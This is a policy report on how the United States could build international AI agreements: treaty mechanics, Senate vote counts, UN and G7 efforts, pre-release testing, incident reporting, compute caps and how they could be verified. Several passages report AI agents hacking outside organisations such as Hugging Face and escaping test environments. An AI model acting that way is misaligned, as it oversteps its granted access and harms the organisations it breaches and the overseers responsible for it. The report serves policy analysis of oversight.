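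A treaty is usually slow because it needs the Senate's consent after the negotiators have finished. If the Senate consents, the president can then decide whether to ratify the treaty. Senators can attach conditions, which he must accept before ratifying, and the other parties must agree to any change senators make to the text. The United States didn't ratify the 1948 Genocide Convention until 1988, but in 2022 the Senate approved NATO membership for Finland and Sweden less than a month after the agreements were signed.

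Scholars estimate that more than 90% of America's binding international agreements are executive agreements. Congress can authorise one in advance, as it did in 2018 for data-sharing agreements with foreign governments, or approve it afterwards, as it did with the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA. The most useful precedent for AI may be the 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit strategic nuclear weapons. Congress approved it by ordinary legislation, and it was meant to last five years while the two governments negotiated a permanent agreement. A temporary limit on AI development could take the same form.

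The president can also make a binding agreement on his own constitutional authority. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was one, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a security agreement with Ukraine among recent cases. Courts have said little about how far this authority goes. Lower courts have held that a conflicting federal law overrides such an agreement when the subject falls under Congress's powers. Those powers include regulating commerce, which covers most of what AI companies do. Trump could use his own authority to agree with Xi that each would warn the other of an AI emergency, but it would be a weak basis for telling OpenAI how to train its models.

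An agreement on military AI would also raise a problem under a 1961 law, which generally bars acts that oblige the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. An agreement about commercial models might fall outside that law, but armed forces can use commercial models too.

Presidents can make political commitments to other countries on their own authority. These commitments are not legally binding, though a government that breaks one may face political consequences. They can cover major issues. In 1975, thirty-five countries made political commitments on territory, human rights and military confidence-building in the Helsinki Accords. The Congressional Research Service also classifies the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 as a non-binding instrument.

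State Department officials consider eight factors when they choose between a treaty and an executive agreement. Several of these factors would favour a treaty, or at least a vote in Congress, for rules on AI companies, because such rules would carry risks for the whole nation, would probably affect state laws and would need new legislation. Another factor is the need to conclude an agreement quickly, which would matter a lot to a president who believed Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents.

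None of these forms of agreement binds a later president very firmly. During the 20th century, it became normal for presidents to withdraw from treaties without asking Congress. In 2020 the Justice Department argued that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before a withdrawal. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress. When members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the justices had the case dismissed without ruling on that question.

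Ansari had worked on the Paris climate agreement at the UN. President Obama joined it without a Senate vote, and Trump has since withdrawn from it twice. Senate approval of the agreement would probably not have stopped him. A law that carries out an agreement is harder to undo, because a president cannot repeal it alone.

### The votes in the Senate

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Before the November election, Republicans held 53 seats and 47 senators caucused with the Democrats (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). If all 47 supported an AI treaty, they would need 20 Republicans to join them.

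The Democrats will have 56 seats, counting two senators who caucus with them, in the new Senate that meets on 3 January 2027 (Associated Press count, cited in Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If every senator votes, a treaty needs 67 votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans to approve one. The 44 Republicans could easily block a treaty if they voted together, because that takes only 34 votes.

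Absences lower the number of votes needed, because the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present. Fifty-six Democrats could approve a treaty on their own only if at least 16 Republicans stayed away, leaving 84 senators. Opponents of the treaty would have a strong reason to attend.

One seat may change hands before the new Senate meets. Brown (2026), the Democrat who won Ohio's special election, explains in his post *Answering your questions* that his predecessor's term ends on 15 December. If the Senate is still in session then, he can take his seat at once, and the Democrats would need 19 Republicans instead of 20 until the new Senate meets.

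These counts assume that every Democrat would vote yes, which is only a guess, although seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump in September for a formal agreement with China. If every Democrat voted yes, Trump would need a quarter of the Republicans in the new Senate to approve a treaty he had negotiated himself. A president can usually win more of his own party's votes than that, so the new Senate would be a smaller obstacle to an AI treaty than Trump's opposition to international control.

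An executive agreement approved by Congress would need fewer Senate votes. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 senators, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. The agreement would also need a majority in the House.

### Rules that would need a statute

Even a treaty that the Senate approves with 67 votes might change nothing for an American AI company. Some treaty provisions are *self-executing*, which means that American courts can enforce them as soon as the treaty takes effect. Others bind the United States under international law, but American courts can't enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Courts have held that a provision requiring the government to spend money needs such a law, and some have said the same of provisions that create crimes or raise revenue. A president cannot make these provisions enforceable without Congress. In 2008 the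 Supreme Court ruled that a presidential memorandum could not make a treaty obligation of this kind binding on a state court.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example of the two steps. The Senate consented to it in 1997, and in 1998 Congress passed a separate act that allowed prosecutors to charge individuals. They later used the act to charge a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered only a minor thumb burn. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover her conduct, because Congress had not clearly meant to take over crimes that states normally handle. A statute to carry out an AI treaty would have to state plainly which companies and conduct it covered, or courts might read it just as narrowly.

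Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to make companies test their models before release, to limit *training compute* (the total number of calculations used to train a model), to impose fines, or to fund inspectors. The president can already direct the government's own use of AI, set many of the terms on which agencies buy it, and control exports of advanced chips under existing law.

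A president can also interpret an old law broadly enough to cover AI. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which he could do without Congress.

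If a president joined an agreement that needed a statute and Congress did not pass one, the United States could break its promise to the other parties. Foreign negotiators know this and might reasonably ask to see the American law first. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would partly meet that request.

### What the president must tell Congress

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because members worried that presidents were making commitments abroad without telling them. At first it covered only binding agreements that did not go to the Senate as treaties. In 2022 Congress extended it to important political commitments, which the statute calls *qualifying non-binding instruments*.

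The secretary of state must now report every month on the binding and non-binding agreements the government finalised the previous month, including the text of each one and the legal authority for it. The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* requires these reports to go to the Speaker, the House minority leader, the two party leaders in the Senate and the relevant committees. Ansari is not among the recipients, so she would have to wait for the State Department to publish the text, which it must do at least every 120 days, with exceptions for classified material and some military matters.

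A political commitment qualifies if officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or most senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this rule to request the text of the arrangement under which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had removed. The secretary supplied it in May.

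Meeks holds the same position on the House committee. If the administration put its AI safety channel with China into a non-binding document, a letter about it from Meeks, even though he is in the minority, would normally require Rubio by law to report the text.

The rule has two gaps. It exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the legal authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and a channel for AI emergencies might well belong to one of them. The law also does not explicitly require officials to put non-binding oral agreements into writing, as it does for binding ones, so Trump and Xi might reach an understanding in conversation that never appears in a report.

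### The UN General Assembly and the American resolution of 2024

A president could seek every country's support for AI rules in the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations, so they would not bind any country.

President Biden did something close to what Ansari asks. She asks Trump to "establish a global framework", and in an October 2023 executive order Biden told officials to lead efforts "to establish a strong international framework" for AI. American diplomats then drafted a UN General Assembly resolution and negotiated over it for nearly four months with other countries, including China and Russia. They also gathered co-sponsors, countries that put their names to a draft resolution.

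The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). It was the Assembly's first resolution on AI. The United States had 123 co-sponsors, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) noted that China was one of them. The Associated Press report in PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (2024) took the lack of a vote to mean that all 193 members supported the resolution. That slightly overstates the support, since a government that dislikes a resolution can let it pass without objecting to avoid a dispute.

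The resolution covers civilian AI systems from design to decommissioning. It encourages governments to develop "regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks", as quoted in IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. It also encourages them to have systems tested and assessed for risk, protect privacy and help poorer countries gain access to the technology. In its strongest passage, the Assembly calls on countries not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law.

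None of this is binding. The text contains no limits on models, no inspections, no deadlines and no duty to report accidents. It leaves out military AI and has no provisions on frontier models or recursive self-improvement. Its title and much of its content concern sustainable development, which probably made it easier for developing countries to support.

*Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) called the resolution a historic step, while the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said it was "just the first step". Both descriptions are fair. American diplomats wrote a text on AI safety and persuaded China to co-sponsor it, which is evidence that an administration can lead on this subject when it wants to. But the resolution placed no duty on OpenAI or any other company, and it did nothing to prevent the breaches of July 2026. The resolution would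 still satisfy the one sentence known from Ansari's letter, because it was a coordinated effort under American leadership that produced a global text on how AI should develop.

Other governments took up the work. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, with American support, on narrowing the "AI divide" between rich and poor countries. According to the American Society of International Law, the resolution does not address military uses. A separate UN text covers only military AI. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session was planned for Geneva in July 2026.

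### The UN Security Council

The Security Council has fifteen members and can impose legal duties on every country in the UN. A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council first met on AI in July 2023 and did so again in 2024 and 2025, but those meetings produced no binding rules.

In September 2003, President George W. Bush told the General Assembly that he wanted a Security Council resolution to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Council adopted one unanimously seven months later. It requires every country to have laws that keep such weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A president could propose a similar duty for the most dangerous uses of AI, and no Senate vote would be needed. China and Russia could each veto the resolution, so the president would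 need to reach an understanding with them first.

### The G7, the AI summits and the safety institutes

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, and the European Union also takes part. It works by consensus and has no permanent staff. In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, it produced the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies that follow the code are expected to test for risks before and after release and share information about incidents. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a system for companies to report how they follow the code.

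France chaired the G7 in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. Trump could then put AI rules at the top of the agenda. China is not in the G7, but it belongs to the larger G20, which the United States chaired in 2026.

The host of an AI safety summit decides whom to invite and leads the drafting of a declaration, and governments then choose whether to sign it. Britain held the first such summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks within limits.

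The summits then moved away from safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary text that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. A president who wanted the summits to focus on safety again could offer to help draft the 2027 declaration or propose an additional meeting in Washington.

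The network of national AI safety institutes does more technical work. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models or study how to test them. The Biden administration convened the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine other members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network makes decisions by agreement and cannot regulate anyone. Its joint exercises have compared how different institutes test the same model. This matters because a rule requiring tests does little good if each country gets a different result.

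The Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That December the network also dropped "safety" from its name in favour of measurement, evaluation and science. China is still not a member. The network is an easy place for a president to begin, since he can give the American institute more work and more staff time without a treaty or a summit.

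### A coalition of allies

A president can also form a coalition with countries he chooses, which is how Amodei's proposal begins. The members can set their own rules for making decisions, and a small group of countries that make chips or host large data centres could considerably influence companies elsewhere.

The Biden administration worked with allies on a binding agreement as well as voluntary ones. In September 2024 it signed a convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that had let the United States and other non-members join the negotiations. The convention mostly covers how governments use AI and exempts national security. The United States has not ratified it.

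Trump's administration has also built a coalition on AI. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration with Japan, South Korea, Britain and other partners on secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The declaration contains no safety rules for models, but many of the governments needed for such rules are already meeting American officials about AI, and a president could add testing or incident reporting to those talks. The United States did not join the Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026.

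A coalition without China would have trouble persuading its own companies to accept a slower pace, because of the prisoner's dilemma Martin describes.

### Direct talks with China

Talks with China require only two governments to agree, and those two oversee most of the companies building the most capable models. They have little record of agreement on AI so far. American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was political, and neither side set up a way to check it. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up their AI safety channel.

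Other countries would have no say in a bilateral agreement, so it could not by itself be the "global framework" that Ansari's letter mentions, but it could be the start of one. In August 1967, after years of argument, the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments demanded changes, including a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature less than a year later. Almost every country has since joined it.

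## What international AI rules could contain and how they could be checked

In the sentence Semafor quoted from her letter, Ansari asks for a global framework but names no rules for it. Companies, researchers and other members of Congress made many proposals. The mildest would have governments agree on how to measure what an AI model can do. The strictest would ban training any model above a certain size and send inspectors into data centres to look for violations. Stricter rules aren't always harder to check, because a large data centre is visible in satellite photographs, while a company can skip a safety test without anyone outside knowing.

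### Shared technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of measuring or doing something. A government that joined an effort on AI standards would send experts to help write them and pay an institute to use them. It could then decide whether to put them into its own law. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's part in several groups already working on such standards, including the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations.

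On June 17, 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, the heads of three leading AI companies, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, attended a closed lunch with the G7 leaders. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that they called for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI. Amodei wanted the coalition to exclude China. He wanted its members to cooperate on trade in chips and critical components, on AI risks in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on "structured access" to frontier models, meaning controls on who may use them and how. Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and assess capabilities and risks impartially. Most of this account comes from an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC and from OpenAI's briefing for reporters.

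Altman developed the idea two weeks later in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". A country that broke the rules could lose access to the best models, which would give the standards some force even without a treaty. Days before the lunch, the Trump administration had shown foreign governments how that power might work when it made Anthropic cut off international access to its newest models on national security grounds. PYMNTS reports that this added to European fears of an American "kill switch".

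On 21 September, a week after the Semafor report, OpenAI published a more detailed plan, which is closer to Ansari's request than any other company text from that month. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for a way to develop compatible national and international standards, and for common measurements and incident reporting. Its last heading is "The United States should lead". A Reuters story, carried by The News International as *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026), quotes the company's warning that leading now would determine whether the country "shapes the global AI framework" or a fragmented system develops around it.

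The standards would come from AI safety institutes in ten countries, working through the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and national industry bodies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists the ten as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is missing, as it is from the existing network of institutes. The standards would cover three areas:

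- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company;
- how people should oversee automated research, including which processes should trigger an immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

OpenAI wrote that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to adopt them, so a country could take part in all the meetings without changing anything at home.

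OpenAI compared its plan to aviation, where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. The comparison supports stronger rules than the company proposed. Aviation standards work largely because national regulators license pilots and certify aircraft, and because a government can restrict airlines from a country whose regulator doesn't meet the standards.

OpenAI was also working on a private alternative. On 15 September it said it was exploring a self-regulatory body with Anthropic and Google, modelled on the American regulator of brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That regulator, presumably the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that can fine or expel its members. A similar body for AI could act faster than governments, but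 its rules would not bind companies that chose not to join.

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, published two days after the Semafor report, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the industry's warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Hongju Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. An international legal rule is a commitment to other governments, so breaking one gives them grounds to respond, whereas governments are free to ignore technical standards.

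### Testing before release

Under a shared testing rule, each country would require developers of the most capable models to submit them to a government institute or an approved evaluator before release. The countries would also agree on the tests, so that a company could not get an easier test by launching its model elsewhere.

OpenAI had proposed the American half of such a rule in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable frontier models before release, but its role would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). In September, Anthropic's policy chief went further and called for a law that would let the government block unsafe models.

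The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a think tank's critique of the blueprint, points out that developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. An international rule with the same design would be weakest in countries with small institutes, and a government that wanted to help its own companies could underfund the tests.

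Evaluators have also asked for common standards. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026), by the head of a human rights group, compares four open letters on AI governance. One of them, "Trust Needs Evidence", came from researchers at two American think tanks in October and had 141 signers. It called for standards that would make evaluations comparable between countries. Without them, Chinese and American officials would have little reason to accept each other's test results.

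A test before release can also come too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so while the company was still testing them internally. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues for an earlier check, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) OpenAI hopes the documents will eventually become "safety cases", the detailed arguments from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power, though it admits that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous.

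### Incident reporting and an emergency channel

A country that promised to tell other countries about AI incidents would first need its own companies to report them to the government, probably under a law. The government would then have to choose which reports to pass on, and to whom.

*The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026), an essay published on 9 September by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposed a narrow version of the companies' duty. Companies would have to give prompt written notice when one of their models gets around another organisation's security without permission and gains significant access to its protected systems or data. The duty would apply during development and testing, so it would cover a case like Hugging Face. But the notice would go to the affected organisation and would not inform other governments. The plan of 21 September was broader.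 *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026) quotes an OpenAI official as saying that the plan's international standards should cover incidents in test settings as well as in the real world.

Governments would have trouble agreeing on what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. AI adds the problem of near misses, such as an agent that finds a way out of its test environment but does not use it.

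A company also can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. Members of Congress complained in August that Anthropic had taken months to discover that its models had hacked outside organisations. Lehane proposed requiring companies to monitor for such behaviour, which would make the reporting duty more useful.

An emergency channel is for cases that cannot wait for a report. Suppose AI agents escape from an American laboratory and attack hospitals in China. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a call from Washington within the hour could prevent a dangerous response. Each country would need to name officials who can take such a call at any time and know enough about the technology to explain what is happening.

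In September 2026, the United States and China were moving towards warning each other about serious AI incidents. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed notifying each other when an incident posed a national security risk. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described a possible hotline, and within days Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel. A government that reported an accident through the channel would have to admit a failure to its main rival and might reveal what its models can do. Either side could therefore keep quiet about an accident, and the other would find out only if the damage spread.

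### Limits on self-improving AI

A limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict how companies do their research. A government would have to decide how much of the work AI systems may do in building new models, and what happens when a company reaches that limit. The government could, for example, require human approval for each new experiment or make the company stop until it passes a safety test.

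Lehane came close to proposing this. He wrote that companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and he asked governments to agree on safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop. If a company could not meet those bars at full speed, he wanted it to put safety first. OpenAI's plan of 21 September did not include such a bar. It called for measuring self-improvement and starting human reviews, and left it to national governments to impose any duty to stop.

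OpenAI had a large stake in how anyone drew the line, because the first goal it lists for itself in its plan is "building an automated AI researcher", with people remaining part of the process. It would be helping to write the measure used to decide when its own main project has gone too far. It also knows more than almost anyone about how such a measure would work, so governments could hardly write one without it.

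Altman and Amodei raised their concerns at the United Nations two days later. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards. Both men warned that AI could escape human control or end up with people who would misuse it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* of the need "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

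Many of the companies' employees also supported having some way to slow automated research. Pielemeier counts 1,386 signatures on their July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", though the statement does not set a limit.

This kind of limit is probably the hardest of the proposals to check. Automated research runs on chips that a company already uses for other work, and from outside, an agent rewriting training software looks like an agent fixing a customer's website. A monitor would need to see the company's records of what its agents did and talk to its staff, which evaluators working inside the company could do. More than 200 people signed a September letter on the minimum conditions for placing evaluators inside companies, according to Pielemeier, and Amodei had promised outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees. That promise covers only one American company, and it is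 hard to imagine China admitting American evaluators to its laboratories on those terms, or the United States admitting Chinese ones.

### A cap on the largest training runs

The strictest proposals would limit training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A government would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP, require a licence or monitoring for smaller ones, and let other countries check that its companies complied. Van Hollen and other senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause, which could take this form, but they did not specify a FLOP limit.

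Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, have drafted a full agreement with numerical limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP for *post-training*, which is further training that makes an existing model more capable or better behaved. Without this second limit, companies could keep improving existing models for years. Countries would have to monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

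The ban would cover even models trained with far less computation than today's most advanced ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, twenty times the limit in the draft.

The drafters chose to count operations because operations are fairly easy to define and measure. A limit on dangerous abilities would address people's worries more directly, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before its developer trains it. A test can show that a model is too dangerous only once the model exists, and by then someone could steal it or it could escape. The notes to the draft refer to arms control treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers listed by name the ships they would scrap.

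*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four concentrate on verification and leave the limits open. The other four, listed here by lead author, give these numbers:

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Limits on the speed of a group of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
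| Scher (the draft agreement) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence or monitoring above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second; ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence or monitoring above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second; ban above 10²⁰ |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand because the bans have different aims. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would let companies keep building quite powerful models under supervision, while one at 10²⁴ would take the industry back to before GPT-4.

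Limits on speed can also give a government more time to respond if it discovers a secret training run before it is finished. The fewer chips anyone can connect, the longer the run takes.

### How countries could check each other

Verification gives one party to an agreement more confidence that another is keeping it, usually by detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as making it hard to lie without getting caught. Governments would have to deal with a country that is caught by other means, such as sanctions or cutting off its supply of chips.

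To verify a cap on training, each government would first give the others a list of its large data centres, with each one's location, owner, power supply, and number and type of chips. It would also declare any planned training run above the reporting threshold.

The other governments would then look for anything missing from the list. They could compare it with satellite images, since large data centres need big buildings, cooling equipment and their own power connections. Ten thousand H100s would be hard to hide because they would draw roughly 15 megawatts with their servers and cooling. A group of sixteen could easily go unnoticed, since it would draw only about as much power as twenty American homes. Governments could also check the list against chip production and sales records. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its records and those of its customers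 would show roughly how many exist. If a country bought 500,000 and declared 400,000, the others would ask about the rest. Counting chips this way gets harder as China makes more of its own, because those records would be held in China, and smuggled chips may not appear in any country's purchases.

The third step is to work out how much training the declared chips could have done. The calculation multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, by the share of that speed they actually reach in training (the *utilisation*), and by the time in seconds. Take 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100. They run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

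10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This run would violate the bans in the first two proposals in the table and would need a licence or monitoring under the other two. A company using these chips would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three days.

An inspector would rarely know the utilisation exactly. If it were anywhere between 30% and 50%, the total would be between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range is narrow enough to check compliance with a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP, but not one of 3 × 10²⁵. Even at full speed, the chips could not exceed 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so an inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. An agreement would also have to define which operations count, because many chips work faster when they calculate less precisely.

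The same arithmetic explains the draft's threshold of 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a hidden group of that size would take about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. But a hundred such groups linked over the internet could reach the ban in 18 days if the links didn't slow them down. In practice the links would slow them somewhat, though engineers are getting better at training across distant sites.

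In the fourth step, inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the declaration, and seal or tag equipment so that nobody could move it unnoticed. They would also need to find out what the chips were doing, because a company might claim to be answering customers' questions when it was training a model. Training usually involves heavy, regular traffic between chips, so inspectors could check the network as well as the power use. They could also ask a company to repeat a short part of a declared run, then compare the result with the company's records.

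This could expose the company's most valuable secrets. A rival who copied a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, onto a portable drive would have the model. Training data and methods are nearly as sensitive. Governments could restrict inspectors to the hardware. To check the software, they could place a computer inside the data centre that examines the records and reports only whether the run kept to the rules. Scientists have tried a similar approach for nuclear warheads, with detectors that confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. Both sides have to trust the device, and each will suspect the other of tampering with it.

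Governments can already exchange declarations, study satellite images, track chip sales and power use, send inspectors, interview staff, and protect whistleblowers who report a hidden project. They would need new technology to make chips that securely record their own work and devices that prove what a company trained without revealing how. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible, but more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections than they might need in ten years, and for the United States and China this may be a bigger obstacle than the missing technology.

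### Software progress and smaller models

A serious objection to all of this is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Suppose that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Nobody can be sure of the future rate, and AI systems that help with research could raise it. At that rate, the model from the worked example would become much cheaper to train:

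| Years from now | Training compute for the same capability | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,333 |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,111 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 370 |
| 4 | 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 123 |

A fixed ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would stop blocking this model after just over a year, and a ban at 10²⁴ would stop blocking it after just over three. After six years, 14 chips of the same kind would be enough, fewer than the 16 that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. To stay equally strict, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to drop to about 3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 10²⁴ after two. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under rules meant for a few large laboratories.

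The objection is stronger against a cap meant to last for decades than against one meant to gain a few years. The same software progress would also make the largest training runs more powerful, so a limit on size would still hold back the most capable models, which are the ones people fear most. Developers also train many small models on a larger model's answers, so preventing the next large model would delay the small ones that depend on it.

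Models that already exist are a harder problem. Outsiders can keep improving open-weight models, and a company can get more out of an old model without new training by letting it work longer on each task or giving it better tools. A cap on training would not have prevented the July breaches, since OpenAI already had the models that carried them out. Testing, monitoring and incident reporting would do more against such accidents.

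The draft agreement would address software progress directly by restricting research into more efficient training methods. Such a restriction would be much harder to verify than a limit on data centres, because a new method can begin as one researcher's idea and need only a few chips for a first test. Democracies would also have to decide how far they were willing to restrict what scientists may study and publish.

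OpenAI's September plan would avoid the problem by defining frontier models through capability benchmarks, so that a small but very capable model would still count. The weakness, as the drafters pointed out, is that a developer learns what a model can do only after training has begun. Governments could combine the two approaches by using compute to decide which training runs companies must declare in advance, and tests during training to decide whether a run may continue.

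The thresholds would still need updating, a job the draft agreement would give to a technical body that follows trends in AI. Member governments would have to let that body repeatedly tighten the limits on their own companies, often based on a forecast.

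## How the administration answered, and the arguments on each side

No reply from Trump or his staff to Ansari's letter has become public. Her office may never have sent the letter, or the White House may have replied privately. Trump did address the idea behind the letter in September. He dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, told the United Nations that he rejected international control of the technology, and then agreed with Xi to set up an AI safety channel.

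### Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly

Trump spoke at the UN for 37 minutes on 22 September. Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026) lists AI after Iran and Ukraine among the main subjects. He reached AI near the end, after a series of complaints about international organisations. *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (Griffing, 2026) quotes these complaints at length. Trump said his administration had stopped the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, from creating a global carbon tax. He called the International Criminal Court a rogue institution with no jurisdiction over Americans, and said, "There is no global government."

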